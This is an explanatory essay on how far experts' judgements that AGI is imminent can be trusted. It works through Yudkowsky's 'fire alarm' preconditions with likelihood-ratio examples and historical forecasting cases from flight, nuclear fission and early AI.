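# What experts' judgements that AGI is imminent rest on, and how far those grounds can be trusted

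## What it means to judge AGI imminent, and the three preconditions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, unlike narrow AI, which does a single task such as playing chess or filtering spam. In 2026, some serious people think AGI has already arrived, while others expect it to take decades. Outsiders can't easily check for themselves, so much policy, investment and worry depend on what experts believe.

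It is less clear what those beliefs rest on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, gave an unflattering answer in October 2017. He wrote that leading AI researchers would come to believe AGI is imminent when they themselves saw how to build it, when their jobs stopped feeling difficult, and when their AI impressed them in ways that still felt magical. These conditions depend on the researcher as much as on the technology. They may still be evidence of when AGI will arrive, and there is a fairly precise way to ask how strong that evidence is, but only after defining what counts as AGI's arrival.

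### One word, several dates

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind and co-wrote the 2026 paper, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. For about twenty years the term's vagueness did little harm. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner compares AGI to a cloud, because from a distance everyone who points at it points in about the same direction. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it might have met all the competing definitions at about the same time.

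AI has improved unevenly. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) collects these figures, which come from OpenAI. When abilities are this uneven, AI can meet one definition of AGI years before it meets another.

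*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI fairly modestly, as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits cognition into ten abilities, following a standard psychological model of human intelligence, and gives each 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The definition deliberately excludes specialised professional know-how, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to work as a tax lawyer.

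The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a much stricter definition of AGI. It required a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human. AI will probably meet the well-educated-adult definition first, but that order isn't certain, because a system that kept excellent notes might do most jobs well while still scoring zero on memory storage.

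Some people believe AGI has already arrived. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believes the company has reached AGI, and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said much the same that month. The AGI Society pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test. In George Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, arguing that learning to predict text made them able to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first, which implies that AGI is not here yet.

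AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* comes close to dismissing the whole question as idle. It argues that crossing a capability threshold doesn't suddenly change what AI does to the world, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives nobody a reason to act. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives a reason to keep the human level as a marker anyway. AI with narrower abilities than people remains a tool that makes people more productive, whereas AI that can do nearly everything people do is more like extra workers. Those workers could include AI researchers, who would speed up the building of their own successors. This argument seems right only if the bar for AGI is demanding, which is a further reason to ask anyone who calls AGI imminent which bar they have in mind.

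A timeline, in the jargon of the field, is a person's estimate of when AGI or some other stated level of AI will arrive. The useful kind is a probability distribution. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Supposing that happens, the same median expert put a 25% chance on its happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The "supposing" does some work here. Multiplying through by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which pushes the even-odds date into the later 2050s. (This is rough, because the medians come from separate questions.)

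A shorter timeline is often a forecast of a different event. In mid-2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" one. The careers advisers at 80,000 Hours complain in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that the stricter Metaculus definition is both too hard, since it includes robotics, and too easy, since a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, but that median is for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* states that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government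 slowing it.

Two people can define AGI the same way and agree on how likely it is to arrive by any given date, yet disagree about whether it is imminent. If both see a 25% chance within five years, one may call that imminent and the other unlikely.

### The 2017 essay and its two lists

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced his essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". The essay responds to people who put off safety work because they think AGI is too far off for anyone to do it productively today. Yudkowsky argued that they are in effect proposing to wait for some future event that will make it clear to everyone that AGI is near, and that they never say what the event is. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist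 Stuart Russell, that if astronomers spotted aliens due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it now. By a fire alarm, Yudkowsky meant a signal that makes it common knowledge that action is due and makes acting socially acceptable. Smoke alone often fails to do this, as psychologists found when they let it seep into a room full of students.

He observed that heads of AI laboratories typically gave three reasons in their popular articles for thinking AGI was far away. Each of his three preconditions is the opposite of one of those reasons.

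| Reason for thinking AGI far off | What would make the same person think it imminent |
|---|---|
| They do not know how to build AGI with present technology, or where to start. | They personally see how to construct AGI with their current tools. |
| Getting modern AI to do anything impressive takes long, painful hours of adjustment, which the public does not appreciate. | Their own jobs no longer give them a sense that everything is difficult. |
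| They spend their days with AI systems and see how stupid these still are, and how they lack common sense. | They are very impressed by how smart their AI is relative to a human, in respects that still feel magical to them and not merely in the parts they know how to engineer. |

The right-hand column is Yudkowsky's inference about what would convince researchers, and he thought it was a bad test. Someone who gives "I don't know how to build it" as a reason for doubt might change their mind before they know how, because of something else such as a trend line. Some forecasters now use trend lines. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, from about 2x now in Kokotajlo's estimate to the level of around 20x at which he expects an Automated Coder. But part of the evidence for the present speed-up comes from surveys of AI company employees about their own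 work, so the forecast still depends partly on a version of the second precondition. Yudkowsky also doesn't say whether a researcher would need all three experiences or only one.

He objected that the preconditions come too late to serve as a warning. A few people at the leading project will see how to build AGI first, perhaps not long before they succeed. To everyone else, large parts of the solution will still seem to be missing, as he thought happened in the early history of flight and nuclear energy. Researchers may never stop finding the work difficult, because laboratories pay them to work on whatever is hard at the time. And he thought an AI that strikes its own makers as smart in a way they can't explain would already be more or less an AGI. He concluded that no sign short of a running AGI will ever be clear enough to make everyone agree that the time has come.

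### Testing a precondition as evidence

Yudkowsky's argument is a claim about probabilities, though he put no numbers on it. Suppose a researcher reports one of the three experiences. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often researchers would have the experience if AGI were near, divided by how often they would have it if AGI were far. If the ratio is 1, the experience is no evidence either way, however vivid it is and however distinguished the researcher.

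As an invented example, suppose "near" means within five years, and that we give this a probability of 20% before hearing from anyone. Suppose also that the feeling, for instance that one's work has become easy, occurs in 60% of near cases and 20% of far ones. The counts for 1,000 such situations are as follows.

| Invented example | Feeling present | Feeling absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | 120 | 80 | 200 |
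| AGI later, or never | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

When the feeling is present, AGI is near in 120 of 280 cases, or about 43%. When it is absent, AGI is near in 80 of 720 cases, or about 11%. The calculation is quicker in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The feeling is three times as common in near cases as in far ones (60% against 20%), so its likelihood ratio is 3, and its presence makes the odds 3 to 4. Its absence has a likelihood ratio of 40/80 = 0.5, which makes the odds 1 to 8. The feeling is decent evidence, but a person who has it should still think it more likely than not that AGI is over five years away, because far cases were four times as common to begin with.

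A sign's strength as evidence depends heavily on its lead time, the interval between the sign appearing and AGI arriving. Suppose the starting estimate is still 20%, but the feeling comes only in the last three months before AGI. Three months is 5% of five years, so if AGI is equally likely to arrive at any point in that window, the feeling will be present today in only 5% of near cases. Suppose it also occurs as a false alarm in 1% of far cases. Its presence then raises the estimate from 20% to about 56%, a larger rise than before, but leaves at most three months to act. Its absence lowers the estimate only to about 19%. Yudkowsky's charge against the laboratory heads of 2017 was more or less that they took reassurance from the absence of a very late sign, when that absence is almost no evidence that AGI is far off.

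The hard part in practice is finding the two frequencies. There is at least a record of the far cases, since researchers have felt optimistic and pessimistic about AI for decades. Nobody has a sample of the near cases. Yudkowsky remarked that if we could watch a thousand Earths, we might learn whether a computer champion at the board game Go reliably comes ten years before AGI, but that nobody knows. Other technologies whose outcomes are known can stand in for the missing sample, though how well they do so is debatable.

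The same feeling in a hundred researchers is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the signs they report are mostly not independent. Two signs with a ratio of 3 each would multiply to 9 and raise the 20% to about 69%, but only if they were independent once one fixes whether AGI is near or far. A single good coding model can make a whole laboratory's work feel easy in the same month, and impress everyone there too.

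Finally, the definition of AGI affects the frequencies because it determines which past years count as near. If Brockman is right that AGI had arrived by September 2026, then a researcher who felt in late 2021 that it was close was correct, since it arrived a few months inside the five-year window. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which its median expert expects no system to meet for decades, the same feeling was a false alarm.

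## Not seeing how to build AGI: why it says little about the date

The first reason the laboratory heads of 2017 gave for thinking AGI was far off was that they did not know how to build it. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that this is almost no evidence about timing, because people can fail to see how a big development will happen fifty years before it, two years before it, and sometimes even after it has happened without their knowledge. His argument is stronger than some of his examples from flight and nuclear energy, and nuclear physics offers better ones.

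### How "I don't see how" becomes "decades"

People who say that AGI is decades away have rarely listed the missing discoveries and added up how long each will take. Yudkowsky thinks a researcher instead imagines building AGI with current tools and ideas, finds no way to do it, and feels that an enormous amount of work remains. On his account, the researcher then translates the size of that feeling into a number of years.

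Researchers who conclude that AGI is far off because they can't see how to build it ignore that tools improve and that other people may know things they don't. They also assume that the route they have in mind is the one that matters. Gwern Branwen's *Technology Forecasting* describes this mistake in pessimists, who picture a single series of steps, notice that one is very hard, and conclude that the technology will fail, although it needs only one of many possible paths to work.

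A proper estimate of "decades" would need a list of the missing pieces and some idea of how hard each one is to get. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone has this understanding until the puzzle is nearly complete. He argues that not seeing how to build AGI feels the same whether AGI is near or far, which amounts to a likelihood ratio close to 1. He doesn't treat "fifty years" as a sign that AGI is imminent, and points out that people were already saying it sixty years earlier.

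### Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi

According to Yudkowsky, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901, two years before they flew, that powered flight was fifty years away. The story comes from Wright's speech accepting a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908. He confessed to having told Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years", and joked that he had avoided predictions ever since (the speech is in *Great Aviation Quotes*). The evidence is therefore a seven-year-old memory of a private remark that Wright, by then famous, told at his own expense.

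Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, reviews each of Yudkowsky's cases and suggests that Wright may have invented the story, misremembered it, or been venting frustration in 1901. Frustration seems the most likely explanation. In May 1900 Wright had written to the engineer Octave Chanute that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*). He also kept working on flying machines after 1901, which would be odd if, at 34, he really expected nobody to fly before 1951.

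Fermi's doubts are better documented, but they were not about dates. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium splits when neutrons strike it, which physicists soon named fission. If each splitting nucleus also released new neutrons, those could split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Fermi, by then at Columbia University, had thought of this himself by the end of January 1939, but nobody had yet measured whether fission released the extra neutrons.

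Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who wanted his colleagues to keep the idea from the Germans, described Fermi's reaction in interviews many years later. According to *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), Fermi first answered "Nuts!" and then said there was a "remote possibility". When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if it is your chance of dying of pneumonia.

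Yudkowsky takes Fermi's 10% estimate to mean that he was 90% confident a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he ran one. That inference is fair, though the gap was closer to four years. But Fermi was guessing about something that hadn't yet been measured, and he didn't hold on to the guess for long. About a month later, on 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons that a chain reaction would need, and Fermi detected them in his own experiment. Within months, Fermi and Szilard were testing whether uranium in water could keep a reaction going.

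Aird adds that events forecast at 10% should happen one time in ten, so Fermi's forecast may have been good but unlucky. A commenter replied that, whatever the number, Fermi plainly lacked most of the information that would settle the question, less than four years before he settled it himself. That seems right, and it is enough for Yudkowsky's purpose. A different quotation would fit his argument best. In it, Fermi supposedly said in about 1940 that net power from fission was fifty years off, but Yudkowsky admits that he kept no citation for it.

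### Rutherford's "moonshine"

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine", according to the next day's *Times* (quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23*, 2011). Fission was discovered only five years later, so Yudkowsky is wrong to write that Rutherford meant net energy from fission.

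Rutherford was talking about firing particles at atoms, as John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had recently done at his Cambridge laboratory with a machine that shot protons at lithium. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of what physicists thought about atomic energy, gives the figures he later used. A lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electronvolts when it splits, but only about one proton in a hundred million hits a nucleus. Even if each proton needed only 20,000 electronvolts, the machine would consume over 100,000 times the energy it released. Rutherford's judgement of that method was right and still holds.

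It is less clear how far Rutherford meant his remark to apply beyond that method. Badash and colleagues give a version that covers only what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The cable that reached New Zealand, printed in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), had no such qualification. A 1939 biography, which Szilard's editors cite, quotes him as saying of commercial control of atomic energy, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so", so despite the qualified version he may have doubted future methods too.

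According to Backreaction's summary, the historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford knew neutrons might succeed where protons failed, and deliberately played down atomic energy to delay a terrible new weapon. There is some support for this. In about 1930 Rutherford approached Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, to suggest that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence.

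Badash and colleagues also report evidence that fits Jenkin's theory badly. Rutherford once told an old friend privately that he slept soundly because, if atoms could be set off, it would have happened long ago on a planet this old. In a January 1936 lecture in honour of James Watt, he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" for getting energy from nuclei, if only someone could produce them using little energy. He is unlikely to have mentioned that prospect in public if he was trying to hide it. If Jenkin is still right, outsiders have an additional problem, because experts' public doubts may not match their private beliefs.

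### Szilard, who gave up at the wrong moment

Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard, who objected, according to The New York Review of Books, that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent. Crossing a London street, Szilard realised that an element which gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, dates this to the next morning. But according to the BBC's *A Point of View*, Szilard told one version in which the idea came at once, on 12 September, and another in which it came in early October after weeks of brooding.

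Szilard had the principle of a nuclear chain reaction but no element that would sustain one. He applied for a patent in 1934 and favoured beryllium, which looked unstable only because physicists were using a wrong figure for the mass of helium. He wanted £2,000 to test all 92 elements one by one, but could not get it. Late in 1938 he ruled out indium, his last good candidate. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent, and asked to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work.

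Hahn and Strassmann found that uranium splits that same month. Szilard heard the news in January and cabled London on the 26th to cancel his letter. Perhaps nobody alive had thought harder about how to make a chain reaction, yet he gave up just as the discovery he needed was made in Berlin, less than four years before the first reactor ran. His case supports Yudkowsky's argument much better than Wright's after-dinner sort of remark does, because it rests on dated letters.

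Niels Bohr is another example. In January 1936 he told the Royal Danish Academy, speaking of practical atomic energy, that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". Fission was discovered less than three years later. According to Badash and colleagues, when Otto Frisch explained it to him in January 1939, Bohr struck his forehead and said they had all been fools not to see it before.

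### How often "far off" is right

These cases could still be cherry-picked. Aird notes that Yudkowsky, Ord and Stuart Russell draw on the same few, probably because they read one another. Someone looking for embarrassing forecasts would find four whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time, so finding four is little evidence of how often experts are right. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that even hand-picked cases are some evidence if they come from a short list. If flight and nuclear weapons are two of the hundred most important inventions, then at least 2% of such inventions took almost the whole world by surprise, though that minimum is not very alarming.

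The sceptics about atomic energy were also right for a long time. In 1914, when H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in a novel, Rutherford said that human control of radioactive decay did not look at all promising, and the first reactor came 28 years later. The enthusiasts were decades early. The American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered in 1900 whether radium would soon light people's bicycles, and after Cockcroft and Walton's experiment in 1932, a newspaper wrote of the end of tiresome manual labour.

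Some of the doubts have held up to this day. Shortly before the discovery of fission, H. C. Dickinson of the US National Bureau of Standards classed atomic energy as possible but out of practical reach. He was thinking of fusing hydrogen into helium. He was proved wrong about atomic energy in general almost at once, but no power station yet runs on hydrogen fusion. People in the 1950s who thought AGI was decades away were also right, unlike the early AI pioneers who expected it within a generation.

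A good record of this kind can be worthless as a guide to timing. The first nuclear chain reaction ran in December 1942. A physicist who announced every January from 1903 to 1942 that nobody would achieve one within ten years would have been right the first 30 times and wrong the last 10, which is 75% accuracy without looking at any evidence. Such judgements help with timing only if experts say "far off" less often as the event approaches, but Bohr, for one, was growing more pessimistic.

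There is little systematic evidence on this. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, complained that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes, either of predictions that came true or of ones that were badly wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, tried to do better by checking forecasts from one famous book. But those forecasts are not a random sample of experts' dismissals, which we would need to answer the question. Kokotajlo proposed starting from a list of inventions that broke sharply with earlier trends, compiled by the research group AI Impacts, and asking how much each had surprised the experts of its time. That list would still favour surprising inventions, though less than Yudkowsky's does. Until someone does this, we know from the nuclear cases that well-informed people can fail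 to see a breakthrough coming, but not how often they do.

### An estimate that never shrinks

A person can reason well and still estimate that AGI is twenty years away right up until it arrives. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, gave a simple example in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. Suppose someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Each roll has a 1 in 20 chance of success, so the expected number of rolls is 20. Earlier rolls don't affect later ones, so the expected number of further rolls is still 20 after fifty failures, and even just before the roll that succeeds. The roller knows beforehand that the last estimate will be badly wrong but can't avoid the error.

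Another commenter objected that the chance of having seen a 1 passes one half after only 14 rolls. This is true (1 − 0.95¹⁴ is about 51%), but it doesn't conflict with Garrabrant's point, because a few very long runs raise the average above 14.

Something similar may hold for AGI. Yudkowsky expected that after the next breakthrough we still would not know how many more were needed. As an invented example, suppose that each breakthrough takes five years and has a 1 in 4 chance of being the last one needed. On average, four breakthroughs are then missing, so the expected wait is 20 years. If a breakthrough arrives and AGI does not, the expected wait from then is 20 years again.

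The table assumes that the true number is four. It compares a project that knows this from the start with one that knows only the 1 in 4 chance.

| Breakthroughs made so far | Years left, as estimated by a project that knows it needs four | Years left, as estimated by a project that does not know how many it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 15 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

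Strictly, the right-hand estimate falls from 20 years towards 15 during each five-year stretch, then returns to 20 when the next breakthrough turns out not to be the last one needed. If breakthroughs instead come at random, averaging one every five years, the estimate stays at exactly 20 years until AGI arrives.

In that random version, the probability of AGI within *t* years is 1 − e^(−t/20). This gives about 22% within five years and 39% within ten, and leaves an 8% chance that it takes more than fifty. So a researcher who expects AGI in twenty years on average should also put more than one chance in five on the next five years, and it is a mistake to read "twenty years" as ruling out AGI soon.

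Work on the chain reaction moved from the right-hand column towards the middle one. Before December 1938 nobody knew whether a suitable element existed, and Szilard had spent years eliminating candidates without being able to measure any progress. By the summer of 1939 the physicists knew that uranium released neutrons, and in July Szilard calculated that uranium combined with graphite looked very promising. Most of what remained was finding pure enough materials and building dozens of trial piles of graphite and uranium until one worked, and a team at that stage can see its estimate of the remaining work fall.

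Much of the disagreement about timelines is over whether AI research is in the first position or the second. One critic of the die comparison said that people can study AI, whereas they can't study a die to learn what it will roll. If researchers also learn from each advance how much is left, their estimates will shrink as AGI gets nearer, and "I still don't see how" will become evidence that it isn't close. The model of the constant estimate holds only if researchers learn nothing from progress about the distance remaining, which nobody has shown to be true of AI.

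### Who it is that doesn't see how

Yudkowsky's other main argument is that "Progress is driven by peak knowledge, not average knowledge." AGI will arrive when the best-informed people, with the best ideas, can build it. Whether an average researcher can see how to build it is only indirect evidence of whether those people can.

The public's ignorance of the first flights illustrates this better than Wright's remark does. The brothers first flew in December 1903. By October 1905 they had an aeroplane that could bank, turn and stay up for half an hour, but according to American Heritage the press and public still knew nothing of it. They did not fly in public until 1908. Orville later observed, as quoted in Air & Space's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*, that scarcely anyone believed in flight until they had seen it. A sensible person could therefore have failed to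 see how humans would ever fly for nearly five years after the first flight.

Yudkowsky overstates the point about nuclear energy. He writes that when the first reactor was running at the University of Chicago, anyone outside the project probably still felt nuclear energy was fifty years away. But newspapers were full of the subject in the spring of 1939. Badash and colleagues quote a headline from that April about physicists at an American Physical Society meeting debating whether their experiments would blow up two miles of landscape. German scientists read a French paper on fission neutrons, published on 22 April, and a government conference on uranium met in Berlin a week later. As long as physicists published, outsiders could follow their work within days. American physicists began to withhold their results effectively only in mid-1940, and from then on the gap widened between what insiders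 and outsiders knew. Aird adds that wartime secrecy makes this history a doubtful guide to AI, whose research was fairly open when he wrote.

How much this admission should change an estimate therefore depends on who makes it. An outsider who will not see how AGI works until someone announces it would say "I don't see how" whether AGI is near or far. The ratio is 1, so the starting estimate of 20% for AGI within five years stays the same.

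Now suppose that the leading project sees how to build AGI three years before it arrives, roughly the interval between Szilard's graphite calculations and the first reactor. If AGI will arrive within the five years, and is equally likely to do so at any point in them, there is only a 40% chance that the leaders can't yet see how to build it. If they also can't see how whenever AGI is more than five years away, hearing them say so lowers the estimated chance of AGI within five years from 20% to about 9%. It is hard for everyone else to know which project leads and whether its members are being frank.

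Sarah Constantin, who was then doing applied work in machine learning, replied to Yudkowsky's essay that the argument was not probabilistic enough. She granted that a secret laboratory might be far ahead of published research, but argued that absence of evidence is still weak evidence of absence. In her view, someone who ignores it because the true frontier might be hidden can be persuaded of almost anything.

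She also pointed out that when she read new papers from the top conferences, she was surprised by how much the field could do about as often as by how little. She would not expect that even mix if hidden research were far ahead of published research, unless the people keeping secrets were more strategic than humans usually are. She admitted that the dates she gave when pressed were inconsistent with one another.

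Her reply is correct, but how much it shows depends on how much leaks out. Suppose that a project within five years of AGI would leave recognisable public traces half the time, and that similar traces would appear 10% of the time even if no project were that close. Seeing none would then lower a 20% probability that AGI is within five years to about 12%, a useful update. If secrecy cut the chance of traces from a close project to 15%, seeing none would lower the probability only to about 19%. Kokotajlo remarked in 2020 that OpenAI had started to become less open, and thought it quite likely that research would be closed by the time the most dramatic advances came. Companies now keep some models unreleased, so published papers offer a reader in 2026 less reassurance than they offered Constantin in 2017.

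## Believing one knows how to build AGI: past and present claims

Researchers have also made the opposite mistake of believing they knew how to build AGI when they didn't, as two founders of the field did in the 1960s. This belief meets Yudkowsky's first precondition whether or not it is correct, so it is good evidence that AGI is near only if people rarely hold it when AGI is far away.

### Simon and Minsky

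In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon said that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had (quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). The two men also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*.

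In 1965 Simon put a date on the larger claim, writing that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" that a man can do. This amounted to predicting AGI by 1985. *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (RealClearBooks, 2020) generously suggests that he may only have been wrong about the timing.

This confidence was based on working programs. Newell and Simon had written one that proved theorems in logic, and they had found a way for computers to avoid trying every possible answer. As Darrach (1970) describes it in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, the computer first looked for the general category in which a solution probably lay, then accepted any solution that was good enough. An MIT professor used this kind of programming to imitate a banker who chose stocks for trust accounts, and the program picked the same stock as the banker in 21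 of 25 cases.

In 1983, Simon still believed that giving a system the ability to process symbols also gives it the ability, "with appropriate programming, to think" (Creative Computing, 1983). But the "appropriate programming" included everything that was still missing.

Marvin Minsky of MIT began more cautiously. In his 1961 survey of the field, quoted by Afflictor, he admitted that a visitor would find only a few machines with any claim to intellectual status, such as ones that proved undistinguished theorems, occasionally beat their designers at games, or could tell hand-printed letters apart. By 1967 he was writing that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". AGIRecord's *Marvin Minsky*, an entry in a database of AGI predictions, takes a generation to be thirty years, which puts the predicted date at 1997.

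In his most notorious prediction, Minsky supposedly told Darrach that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself and reach genius level within months. Minsky reportedly insisted later that the magazine had misquoted him. This is quite possible, since Darrach was not a careful reporter (he calls Alan Turing "Ronald"). But Darrach also put the prediction to other AI researchers, and a common reply was "give us 15 years". Even without Minsky's line, the article is evidence that several people in the field expected AGI by about 1985.

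### What they had missed

The article's main subject, a robot called Shaky at the Stanford Research Institute, shows why they were so hopeful. Darrach watched a scientist tell Shaky to push a block off a platform. Shaky searched several rooms, found the platform too high for its wheels, pushed a ramp against it, rolled up and shoved the block off. In *Real-World Machines*, Minsky (1968) had described a camera and mechanical arm at MIT that could recognise blocks on a table and stack them into a tower without step-by-step instructions.

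The researchers knew some of what was missing. Shaky understood about 100 words of English, and no program could learn by reading a book. In the autumn of 1970 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert started a two-year crash effort to make a computer understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, a funding request to the Pentagon's research agency, described the field's most important problems as those of "using many different kinds of knowledge in the same system".

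They had found the gap but underestimated its size. If the knowledge behind one line of a rhyme takes a page to write down, ordinary adult knowledge takes an enormous number of pages, and nobody had a way to write them or to have a machine learn them. This was hard to see when working with blocks on a table, because a robot needs very little knowledge to deal with them. Minsky later said in an interview for Web of Stories that in the early 1960s he had tried to write a book about how intelligence works but "didn't know enough".

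Critics were also wrong on specifics. According to RealClearBooks, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. By 1970, the program Mac Hack could beat some gifted amateurs.

### Altman's claim and the case for scaling

The best-known recent claim came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in his January 2025 blog post *Reflections* that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (Altman, 2025). Time pointed out that OpenAI has traditionally defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

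Altman didn't describe a method or list what remained to be done. He came closest when he remarked that OpenAI had moved on to models capable of complex reasoning. In the same post he wrote that there was "still so much we don't know". He also predicted that AI agents "may" start working for companies during 2025 and noticeably affect their output, but the word "may" makes this prediction hard to prove wrong.

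That December, Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that "it now looks like we have a shot to succeed at our mission". This sounds less sure than his earlier claim, but the mission is for AGI to benefit everyone, which is harder than building it. If OpenAI's president was right to announce AGI in September 2026, Altman's earlier confidence was justified within twenty months, though nobody yet knows whether it was justified under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI.

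Most people assumed he meant scaling, which means training larger networks on more data with more computing power. The best argument for scaling is that part of its progress is predictable. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as these inputs grow. In 2023 the company reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Simon had no comparable way to predict progress. But the curve gives only the error, and nobody knows what level of error corresponds to being able to do a person's job, so anyone who extrapolates the curve to AGI has to guess that level.

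IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview of the field, credits scaling with the broadest gains in ability so far. It also gives the usual objection that people still have to formulate the problem, choose the network's design and prepare its training data. Critics most often doubt that scaling alone will provide lasting memory, causal reasoning, or the ability to learn new things without forgetting old ones.

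Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed a system that learns a "world model", largely by watching, and uses it to plan and to predict the results of its actions. The system would predict abstract features of a scene and ignore details such as the exact movement of every leaf. LeCun divided it into six modules but left open how one of them would learn to break a task into smaller goals. His route is much more specific than Altman's, though that doesn't show it is right.

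### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, surveyed its community for a report published in March 2025. In the survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

News outlets tended to narrow the survey's question. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* described it as about adding computing power and data to current models, and a caption in Barfield's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* described it as about large language models. The original wording covers every current approach, so the respondents' doubt was broader than these reports suggest.

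AAAI (2025) gives 475 as the number of respondents to the whole survey, in which people chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those in AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on robots and other AI with a body. If the AGI theme drew a similar share, the 76% is a percentage of about 150 to 260 people. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported it as 76% of 475.

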